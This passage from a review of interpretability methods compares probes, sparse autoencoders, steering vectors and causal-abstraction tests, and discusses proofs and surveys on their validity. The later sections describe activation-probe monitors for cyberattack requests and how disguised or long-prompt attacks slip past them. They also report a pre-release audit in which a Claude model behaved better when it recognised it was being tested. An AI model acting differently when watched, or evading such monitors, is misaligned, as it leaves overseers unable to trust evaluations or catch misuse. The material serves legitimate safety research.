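None of these comparisons tests whether the score itself is valid. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, object that benchmarks such as RAVEL measure desirable properties without checking whether a method has recovered a mechanism known to be correct. They collected ten simulated systems with accepted explanations and tested over thirty metrics on them. In one system, the low-level model is a set of gas particles and the high-level model is the ideal gas law. Others include a processor simulated transistor by transistor and a transformer whose weights come from a compiled program.

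Each system also came with wrong explanations, made by altering the high-level model, the low-level model or the map between them. A good metric should give the right explanation a low error and the wrong ones a high error. Across the collection, causal metrics were best at separating right explanations from wrong ones.

They then designed six harder cases in which the wrong explanation looks right under observation or fails only under certain interventions. Probing accuracy and other measures that don't use interventions could not consistently detect the errors. IIA detected only two of the six. It compares only final outputs, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables, and it doesn't test parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

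Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that does both, the causal abstraction error. It samples interventions on the high-level variables, makes the matching interventions in the system, and averages the disagreement between the two. On some samples it also overwrites the unmapped parts of the system with random values, since an explanation that omits them implies that they don't matter. The measure detected all six errors, but missed two when the random overwriting was left out.

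In the running example, this test would reject the counting algorithm, because h3 is unmapped and random values in it change the output. So the stricter measure tests a stronger claim than IIA does, one that also covers states the network never reaches on its own.

Detecting a wrong explanation takes more interventions when its errors are rare. For a compiled transformer that ranks the tokens in a sequence, one wrong explanation gave the wrong rank only when the first token was the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect this error grew in proportion to the length of the sequence. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough.

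This study is limited as an evaluation of the four interpretability methods. Its researchers supplied the alignment maps by hand, so it tests ways to judge explanations but not ways to find them. They also designed both the winning measure and the six cases.

### Does DAS win because the tests favour it?

DAS trains on the quantity that RAVEL's Cause score and MIB's variable track measure, whereas SAEs train without labels. A defender of SAEs can reasonably object that the comparison therefore favors supervised methods and gives little evidence about which method describes the network better.

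The objection is partly right, because DAS can learn whatever directions raise the score, while an SAE's latents are fixed before the benchmark begins. In RAVEL, DAS often did best when it could exchange 512 or 2,048 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. Testing on new entities or prompts guards against memorisation, but DAS still has the advantage of being trained for what the benchmark measures.

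In RAVEL, the advantage depends closely on what the method is trained to do. Ordinary DAS is trained on Cause but not on isolation, and it scored 46.5 for familiar Nobel laureates in new prompts, well below the probe's 60.1. When Huang and colleagues added isolation to the training objective, the score rose to 69.2.

The same effect appears among gradient methods in MIB. On GPT-2, edge attribution patching scores a distance of 0.03 when it estimates the effect of replacing activations with those from altered prompts, which is the replacement the test uses, and 0.29 when it estimates the effect of replacing them with an average. The version that uses averages does slightly better on the known circuit, with an AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.73.

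However, SAEs do use labels in these benchmarks. RAVEL selects latents with a classifier trained on the attributes. MIB trains the mask over latents on IIA itself, as it does the mask over neurons, and neurons still score higher on most variables. The objection about supervision doesn't apply to that comparison, because both sets of units have the same supervision and neither was built for the task. SAE reconstruction error may account for some of the gap, since neurons have none.

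The gap between detection and steering also remains. In AxBench, difference of means and probes learn from the same labels, so supervision can't explain why one steers better than the other. Training a vector to steer doesn't guarantee that it will steer well either, since the vector trained only for steering came last.

Every one of these benchmarks starts with a concept or an algorithm that a person has already named. None gives a method credit for proposing a variable that nobody had thought of, which is the main reason to train an SAE, so the results don't show that SAEs fail at discovery. DAS's lead over other methods also doesn't prove that the network itself uses the directions DAS finds, particularly since alignment searches can score well even on untrained networks.

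The table sets representative scores beside the kind of claim that each can support.

| Method | Score | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 AUROC in AxBench (chance 0.5) | Detection of a concept |
| Linear probe | 0.098 out of 2 in AxBench | Control of output |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 in RAVEL (no edit, about 48) | Causal role of an attribute |
| Edge attribution patching with IG over inputs | Distance of 0.02 on Qwen in MIB (random 0.72) | Causal importance of connections |
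| SAE latent with published label | 0.695 AUROC in AxBench | Detection of a concept |
| SAE latent with published label | 0.165 out of 2 in AxBench | Control of output |
| SAE latents chosen by mask | 54% IIA for answer position in Gemma in MIB (neurons 63%) | Causal role of a variable in an algorithm |
| Difference-of-means steering vector | 0.239 out of 2 in AxBench (prompting 0.894) | Control of output |
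| DAS | 56.5 in RAVEL (60.1 when also trained on isolation) | Causal role of an attribute |
| DAS | 76% IIA for answer position in Gemma in MIB | Causal role of a variable in an algorithm |

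## Proofs and tests that question causal abstraction as the standard

A method's failure to fit causal abstraction counts against it only if causal abstraction can distinguish true explanations from false ones. Sutter and colleagues proved that it cannot do so when the alignment map may be any reversible function. Their theorem covers interchange interventions, the tests researchers run in practice.

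The theorem casts doubt on the claim that a network implements an algorithm if it passes an interchange test. It does not make probes better evidence, because the proof that a probe cannot show whether a network uses some information depends only on how researchers train probes and holds even if one rejects causal abstraction.

### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem applies to any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

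1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. All finite texts satisfy this.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
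5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The second condition is strong, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet it if rounding is ignored. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network produced matching activations. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier work suggests that it rarely does.

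The running example does not meet the second condition, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce the activation (1, 1, 0), so no alignment map can fit an algorithm with a variable for the first input alone. The network still keeps enough information for a map to fit other wrong algorithms.

### A wrong algorithm with a perfect score

Another algorithm has a variable E, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. It outputs 1 if E is 1 or if both inputs are 1. It gives the right answer on all four inputs but disagrees with the counting algorithm under intervention. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), E stays at 0 and the algorithm outputs 0, whereas exchanging h1 makes the network output 1. With h1 standing for E, the IIA is 12/16, or 75%.

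The alignment map can rewrite each activation as a vector z before the exchange and convert it back afterwards. If it leaves every real activation unchanged, so that z = (S, S, 0), then exchanging the first coordinate between inputs with different values of S creates a vector, such as (1, 0, 0), that no input produces. The map can convert this vector back to any spare activation, including one that gives the output the wrong algorithm predicts.

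| S in base | S in source | z after exchange | Output predicted by the wrong algorithm | Activation the map substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 5, 0) |
| 0 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 6, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 7, 0) |
| 1 | 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 8, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | (1, 9, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | (1, 10, 0) |

The values of h2 in the last column don't affect the output. They only keep the rows distinct so that the map is reversible. With this map, the wrong algorithm has an IIA of 100% on all 16 pairs. The network has not changed, and all the evidence for E comes from the table.

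The general proof works the same way. Sutter and colleagues choose a map in which every coordinate identifies the entire input, so the mixed vector after an exchange shows which inputs went into it. This is enough to work out what the algorithm would output. The map then converts the vector to an unused activation that leads to that output. Such an activation always exists because there are only countably many inputs, while uncountably many activations lead to a given output.

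The first coordinate of z formally stands for E, yet it contains all of S. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that exact agreement between two models under matched interventions does not establish where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

### Perfect alignment with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest selected individual neurons, the next rotated the activations, as in DAS, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

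One task was indirect object identification, which means finishing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's only variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, exchanging half of the rewritten coordinates at the middle layer. With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% in untrained models with random weights. The algorithm could also be fitted, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, although neither can do the task.

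The other main task was hierarchical equality, the comparison of two pairs of objects. In an untrained network, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In the trained network, whether the equalities seem easiest to find in early layers depends on the choice of map. Rotations gave a much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier ones, but non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores at every layer.

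Untrained networks do not solve these tasks, so the theorem does not cover them. They can still pass the test because the base and source inputs in a test pair usually differ, which lets a flexible map produce the right answer itself. If the two inputs were the same, the exchange would change nothing and the network would still output its wrong answer.

Learned maps have limits. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object into a variable, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map for this algorithm on 1.28 million examples, IIA on those same examples did not exceed 55%. When they trained it on only 1,000, IIA on the training examples exceeded 99%, evidently because the map could memorise a lookup table of that size.

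### Restrictions on the alignment map

A lookup table fails on inputs that its maker left out. If someone builds the table above without the input (1, 1), only two rows remain, and the map gives the wrong output on four of the seven pairs that include (1, 1). Testing on new inputs is therefore a natural safeguard, but only some new inputs expose the failure. Sutter and colleagues got 100% on random networks even though they tested their maps on unseen sentences.

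They then used different names in the training and test sentences. For the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, none of the maps they trained still fit the algorithm. For the trained model, the non-linear map still fit perfectly and the rotation scored reasonably high. This is the best evidence that interchange interventions can distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that has not, although it comes from one model and one task.

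The more common safeguard is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the IIA of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while the IIA of an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot formally justify the intuition. The IIA of rotations also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even rotations may partly learn the task.

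Restricting the maps to linear ones would be wrong if networks stored variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store variables this way when they learn to repeat sequences, but it reports no known case of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although some features in these models do need several dimensions.

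Linear maps can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* finds that rotations fail to recover meaningful representations on tasks that need more expressive maps, but that combining a rotation with a more general linear map makes spurious pathways more likely. In one case, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural. *Parasite Features* still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check each apparent pathway.

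Researchers could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They debated the same trade-off for probes, and proposed control tasks and measures of how much information a probe needs to encode the labels. Sutter and colleagues note that they never agreed on an answer. CausalGym applied control tasks to interventions, and an untrained network provides a similar control. Under this control, the eight-layer map would get no credit on the original split of the sentences, because it scores almost 100% whether or not the network is trained.

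SAEs restrict the alignment map in a way that this debate tends to overlook. Training fixes an SAE's directions before anyone proposes an algorithm, so the directions cannot encode that algorithm's predictions as the lookup table does. Researchers can still select latents afterwards, but this gives them much less freedom than training a new map. An IIA of 70% from latents fixed in advance is therefore better evidence than the same score from a map trained to maximise it. Gradient scores and steering vectors need no alignment map, so the theorem does not affect them.

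### Do linear maps borrow their support from probes and steering?

The following argument is original to this reference. Causal abstraction is informative about a network only if alignment maps are restricted, and the usual restriction is linearity. But much of the reason to expect linear representations comes from the success of linear probes, SAEs and steering vectors. If causal abstraction relies on these findings, it cannot also be an independent basis for deciding which of them to trust.

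The dependence is limited because a researcher who uses DAS assumes only that the network stores variables in linear subspaces in general, not that any particular probe direction is causal. Researchers can still use an interchange intervention to reject a direction, as happened with the OLS direction for birth year in Llama. The more serious weakness is that neither decoding nor steering shows that the network itself reads a variable linearly.

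An argument from architecture would avoid this dependence. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to explain why the same three methods succeed. Parts of a transformer pass information on through linear operations, such as the unembedding, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. If such an operation reads a feature by computing w · h, where w is a fixed vector and h is the activation, then two activations with the same reading can differ only in directions at right angles to w. All the information the operation receives about the feature must therefore lie along w, whatever the context.

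The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on its premise. Saurez and colleagues define features as those whose value a linear operation can recover. The theorem shows that features read linearly have linear representations, but it doesn't show that a network reads every important feature this way. In the running example, the operation min(1, h1) reads h1 linearly and then discards the difference between 1 and 2. A deep network repeats such steps many times, and the theorem doesn't show that every intermediate variable in an algorithm is read linearly on its own.

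Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear output stage with a non-linear one. The network was about 95% accurate on held-out problems, but in some runs a linear probe on its final activations was right only about 20% of the time. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. So a non-linear output stage allows representations that linear methods miss, which fits the theory.

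For their main evidence from language models, they compared the direction of Llama 3 8B's activation for a class name such as "France" with the directions of its activations for phrases that only imply the class. In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, the name was closer to phrases about its own class than to phrases about other classes. The comparison involves no intervention, so it provides the same kind of evidence for shared linear structure as probes do. Architecture gives an independent reason to try linear maps first, but researchers should still state that using them in a particular test is an assumption.

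### Exchanges that act through dormant units

Even a rotation can produce a misleading result. In the running example, the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 combines the unused unit h2 with h3, which is 0 on every input. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's component along this direction with the source's changes the activation from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1). The output becomes 1, as the counting algorithm predicts. With base and source reversed, the activation becomes (2, 1, −1) and the output is 0, again as predicted.

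On these two inputs the direction has an IIA of 100%, although exchanging h2 or h3 alone never changes the output. The difference in h2 between the inputs determines how far the exchange moves the activation, and the resulting movement in h3 changes the output. With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) added, the direction's IIA falls to 50% (8 of 16 pairs), below the 62.5% for h2.

Makelov and colleagues described this danger in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). In Sutter and colleagues' summary, patching a subspace can change behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature. Makelov and colleagues called such cases interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating subspaces, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Jørgensen,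 Gresele and Weichwald repeated the second point in 2025.

The example supports part of each position. The exchange changes the output, so its effect is real. But the network does not use this direction to carry S, because h3 never changes on real inputs. A researcher can check whether a network uses a direction by exchanging the direction's components separately or by testing a wider range of inputs.

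This narrows the difference between interchange interventions and steering. A steering vector can act through h3 directly, whereas an interchange intervention can do so only through something that varies between real inputs. Probing doesn't reveal the problem either, because a probe with weights (0, 1, 1) predicts S perfectly, although ridge regression would rule out those weights.

### More than one explanation of the same network

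Several explanations can still qualify even when the map is suitably restricted. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues enumerated every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that different circuits, algorithms and alignments could meet the usual criteria at the same time. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. They call alignment with an algorithm necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

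How much this non-uniqueness matters depends on whether the explanations conflict. In the running example, the count and the yes-or-no variable both fit without conflict, because they describe the same process at two levels of detail. The algorithm with E conflicts with both, because it predicts a different output when someone swaps the variable's value between (0, 0) and (1, 1). With h1 as the variable, the counting algorithm scores 100% on the test and the algorithm with E scores 75%. With an unrestricted map, they score the same. SAE latents and steering vectors have comparable non-uniqueness problems, so it would be unfair to criticize those methods for them and overlook the one in causal abstraction.

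Differences between circuits often don't reflect different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The extraction method removes connections one by one when patching them has little effect. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, which might suggest that the models use different mechanisms to copy them.

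But connections found for only one group of tokens also helped with the other groups. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the internal representations of rare and common tokens were interchangeable. Even for the same group, repeated extractions gave different circuits. The tests can detect a real difference, as they did in small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues had trained to use two separate rules. So two lists of important components, whether from patching or from gradients, can differ even when the mechanism is the same. Here interchange interventions helped to settle whether the mechanisms differed, which comparing the lists could not do.

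Sun and Toneva show that evidence without a named algorithm can also help. They built 600 transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 once. The transformers used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. All were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them. They then measured how well a linear transformation could turn one network's activations into another's, and used this to compute a score that is high when two networks appear to share an algorithm. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The comparison uses associations between activations, as a probe does. But to apply it to a trained network, one must also alter components that don't matter to the network's behaviour, and finding those components requires interventions.

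### Sorting inputs by where an abstraction holds

An IIA depends on which pairs a researcher tests, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends stating the distributions of inputs and interventions before reporting a score, and giving a confidence interval with it. By the paper's simplest formula, estimating an IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 interventions, and to within 1 point about 18,400. The formula is conservative, but it suggests that a gap of a point or two between an SAE and a probe may be noise in a test of a few hundred pairs. It also assumes that the researcher sets the number of tests in advance and doesn't stop early when the result looks good.

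A precise average still does not show where an explanation fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs to find where it does. They link two inputs if exchanging values between them gives the predicted output in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, so that the explanation holds almost perfectly within it. They also train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, which guards against a grouping that fits only the original inputs.

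They tested the procedure on GPT-2 Small after training it to compute the logical formula "(A and B) or C". They began with a deliberately crude high-level model that contained only the final answer. DAS found a place early in the computation that seemed to carry the answer, with an IIA of about 78%. Such a score could mean that the alignment is noisy, that the variable is only partly right, or that the network mixes several strategies.

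Sorting the inputs into two groups gave a clear explanation. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the answer was C, and in the other, "A and B" was always true. Exchanges worked within each group but often failed between them, as one would expect if that place carried only C. A calculation supports this reading. If A, B and C are each true half the time, exchanging C alone gives the predicted answer in about 81% of random pairs, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues observed.

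Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a variable and searched again. DAS found a nearly perfect match for it at one place and a partial match at an earlier one. They sorted the inputs for the partial match and found that A was a further variable. Examining where one explanation failed led them to a better one, which an overall IIA could not have done.

SAEs can contribute to this procedure even if they don't qualify as explanations themselves. A classifier trained on SAE latents predicted which group new inputs belonged to, and its predictions largely agreed with those of a classifier trained on the truth values of A, B and C. On a task with no known formula, a researcher could guess the missing variable by examining the latents that best separate the groups. The latents would only need to correlate with the groups, because another round of interchange interventions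 would test the new variable. However, Li and colleagues already knew the formula for the logic task, which made it much easier to recognise what separated the groups.

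## What published studies claim and what practical uses need

A probe with 95% accuracy shows that a concept is decodable, and a researcher who claims only that doesn't need to run an intervention. A method's shortcomings matter when researchers claim more than it can establish, or when someone relies on it for a purpose its evidence doesn't cover. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot survey of how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports.

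### A survey of 186 claims

The survey graded 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026, using Pearl's three levels. Each claim got one grade for the strongest evidence the paper's method can provide and another for the strongest reading of the claim's wording. A claim has a gap if its wording has the higher grade.

| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Linear probing, recording which SAE latents fire | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
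| Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering, DAS | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary or unique, patching to answer a question about one prompt | "encodes", "represents", "controls", "the circuit" |

Of the 185 claims that could receive both grades, 99 (53.5%) had a gap between the two, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the result. The average rate was highest in papers that search for circuits (64%) and lowest in applied papers (35%).

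Joshi and colleagues stress that a gap means readers could take a claim too strongly, not that the finding is wrong. They grade strictly, giving "may encode" the same grade as "encodes". Some authors also write "the circuit" just to mean the circuit they found. When they stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventional wording, Joshi and colleagues found that the rate fell to 47.0%.

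The survey doesn't name most of the papers, but it describes typical overstatements. A probing study claims that a model "encodes" a concept when it has shown only that a classifier can predict the concept from activations. An SAE study claims that a latent "represents" deception when the evidence is only that the latent fires on texts about deception. A steering study claims that a vector "controls" a concept when the experiment showed only that adding the vector shifts the output.

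For probes, Joshi and colleagues also give an example, the claim that BERT encodes parts of speech. They say that erasing this information through amnesic probing had little effect on BERT's word predictions. But accuracy clearly fell in both the original experiment and the more precise rerun. Phrase boundaries would have been a better example, because probes could decode them and erasing them did not reduce accuracy.

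### How reliable the grades are

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, first graded the claims with human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then independently graded all the claims using the same written instructions.

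Joshi and colleagues measured agreement among the seven models' grades with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for methods, 0.56 for wording and 0.56 for the size of the gap. They had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement on methods and wording, so agreement on wording fell short. All seven models agreed on the wording grade for only 34% of claims.

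The share of claims graded as having a gap ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original, more interactive grading. Joshi and colleagues call a range of 47% to 54% robust, but that range reflects only how they treat conventional wording, and their confidence interval reflects only which papers they sampled. The seven models average 51%, so "about half" is a reasonable central estimate, but the uncertainty is much wider than either range suggests. The models could also share biases, since they probably learned from much of the same interpretability literature.

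Some of the disagreement comes from how terms are classified. The survey's instructions place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, whereas the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore has the largest possible gap between claim and evidence under the instructions, and no gap under the checklist. The instructions also place interchange interventions at the intervention level, while the checklist places them at the counterfactual level.

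### Counterfactuals that a rerun can answer

These inconsistencies arise because it is hard to say what counts as counterfactual evidence. Joshi and colleagues consider a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its activation at layer 5 had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in".

Pearl's procedure for counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction infers the unobserved factors behind the case from what happened, action changes the variable in question, and prediction works out the new result with those factors held fixed. Abduction is the hard part in medicine, for example, because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it. To say what would have happened without the drug, a doctor has to make assumptions about everything else that affected that patient.

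Joshi and colleagues say that standard activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require. But a neural network is already a complete causal model, because its fixed weights and the exact input, which the experimenter has, determine every activation. If the network picks its words at random, the experimenter can save the random numbers and reuse them. There is then nothing left to infer by abduction, and rerunning the network with one activation changed shows what it would have done on that prompt.

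Researchers usually compute an average effect over many prompts from such reruns, so they already have the answer for each prompt. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this. Under their instructions, patching counts as counterfactual evidence when it addresses one particular prompt. One open question they list is when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

However, a rerun can't settle a counterfactual about a concept unless the researcher knows which activations represent it. In the running example, the input (0, 0) gives the output 0, and the question is whether the output would have been 1 if the network had represented the count S as 1. Setting h1 to 1 gives an output of 1, while setting h2 to 1 leaves it at 0. Both results are exact, but the researcher needs an alignment map from S to a unit to know which result answers the question.

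Claims of uniqueness are hard to prove for a different reason. Removing a component and rerunning the network can show that one answer depended on it. But showing that only one set of components can produce a behaviour requires ruling out every other set, and a model with 64 blocks has about 18 billion billion subsets of blocks. Reruns on past prompts also don't establish what will happen on new ones, and some counterfactuals involve things outside the network, such as how a user would have replied to a different answer or what the model would have learned from different training data.

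Most of the one-level gaps in the survey come from patching studies that use words such as "performs", "encodes" and "the circuit". The ability to rerun a network does not close these gaps, because the claims concern concepts or uniqueness, but it does suggest that Pearl's levels are an awkward scale for such claims. Supporting the claim that h1 encodes S requires a high-level model, an alignment map and a test of both, whichever level we assign to "encodes".

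### Judging methods by proxy tasks

Some researchers think the field should worry less about such claims and more about whether its methods solve problems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now starts from a practical goal, such as making future models behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. It then picks a proxy task, which is a problem in current models where measurable success would be evidence of progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing and steering, and develops new ones only if those fail.

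The team made this change partly because of its experience with SAEs. For much of 2024 it judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with few active latents, and it came to think it had learned little this way about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that probes built on a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. It concluded that SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it.

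Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Two internal explanations may both account for success on the proxy while only one predicts success elsewhere, and unless the evidence rules out the other, nobody knows when the method will fail. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and the same poor results of SAE probes on unfamiliar data. They think identifiability conditions would have made that failure predictable.

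A pragmatist can answer that a proxy task exposed the failure. The conditions also rest on assumptions about how concepts vary in the data, and a developer can't fully check these for data that doesn't exist yet. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that even when the conditions hold, they guarantee only that a method recovers a particular representation, not that the network uses it. A developer who wants a method to work on a new kind of input can test it on that kind of input.

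This answer works only for inputs the developer can anticipate and obtain. Google DeepMind is ultimately concerned with future models, which may differ from current ones in ways that no current test covers. The team warns that optimising for a proxy can defeat the proxy's purpose. For instance, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change of direction, considers this the main risk of the approach. But an explanation that passes every causal test on a current model may not hold for future models either, since they may work differently.

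In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objects to the choice of goals, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used. The post allows exploratory work but recommends setting a time limit and then finding a proxy task to validate the results. The team aims for two weeks, though it says the ideal length will vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats pragmatic work and complete reverse-engineering as two of six research orientations with different goals and trade-offs.

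Joshi and colleagues accept that tasks differ in how precisely a method must identify its variables, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Suppose a network has two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, and a method recovers only their sum u = z₁ + z₂ and difference w = z₁ − z₂. A linear classifier can still detect z₁, because z₁ = (u + w)/2. But raising u by 1 while holding w fixed raises both z₁ and z₂ by ½, which is unacceptable if the edit should change only z₁.

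### Probes as monitors

Developers use probes as classifiers to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe adds little to the cost of running the model because it uses activations the model already computes, whereas checking every request with a second language model can double that cost.

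Many legitimate questions about security resemble attacks, and real traffic differs from training data. Prompt length was the hardest difference to handle. Some test prompts contained a harmful request buried in whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens long. Others contained an attack disguised as part of a narrative written by a language model. The table gives error rates in percent, with a prompted language model for comparison.

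| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 14.15 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 43.39 |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 |
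| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 20.65 |

The first probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a request of 900 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only a thousandth of the average. This probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones. Using the highest moving average instead solved that problem but caused too many false alarms. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It handled long prompts well, although Kramár and colleagues trained it without any long prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better overall but cost 22 times as much to train.

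The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way but combine scores across tokens differently. An interchange intervention on the learned direction would therefore not have shown why only one of them fails on long prompts, but a test on long prompts did. This supports the pragmatists, since a monitor needs a correlation that holds on new inputs and can work even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads.

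Causal evidence might still help against people who try to evade a monitor. An attacker has to preserve the information the model uses to produce a harmful answer, but can change anything else. A probe that reads this information could therefore be harder to evade. Kramár and colleagues did not test this, but their selected probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

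They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. The combination could also beat the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

Anthropic has developed a similar system, described in *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This adds about 1% to the computation. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with a baseline that checks whole exchanges, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. In earlier work on monitors that need little computation, Anthropic cautioned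 against trusting good results on held-out data until people have tried to defeat the monitor with attacks adapted to it.

### Steering in a pre-release audit

Developers have also used steering to examine a model before release. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it thought it was in one. When Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

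The researchers made the steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods and measurable goals. The researchers only partly understood how the model recognised tests, but they could still use steering to show that the 0% figure was unreliable.

The meaning of the 8% figure is less certain. The auditors want to know how the model would behave if it represented the situation as real. Subtracting a vector might reveal this, or it might cause misbehaviour by disturbing something else. Google DeepMind describes telling these apart as a core difficulty of such work.

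An audit therefore needs more than evidence that the vector changes the output. One useful control would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and check that misbehaviour doesn't rise as much. Another would be to steer the model on tasks that it already takes to be real. The vector should make little difference there if it only removes awareness of being tested, so if misbehaviour rises on those tasks too, the 8% is probably at least partly a side effect. These controls resemble the isolation score in RAVEL, which measures whether an edit leaves other attributes unchanged.

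### Matching the evidence to the use

The audit edits the model to explain what the model does without the edit. Editing and explaining need different evidence, so the table lists them separately and adds monitoring as a third use.

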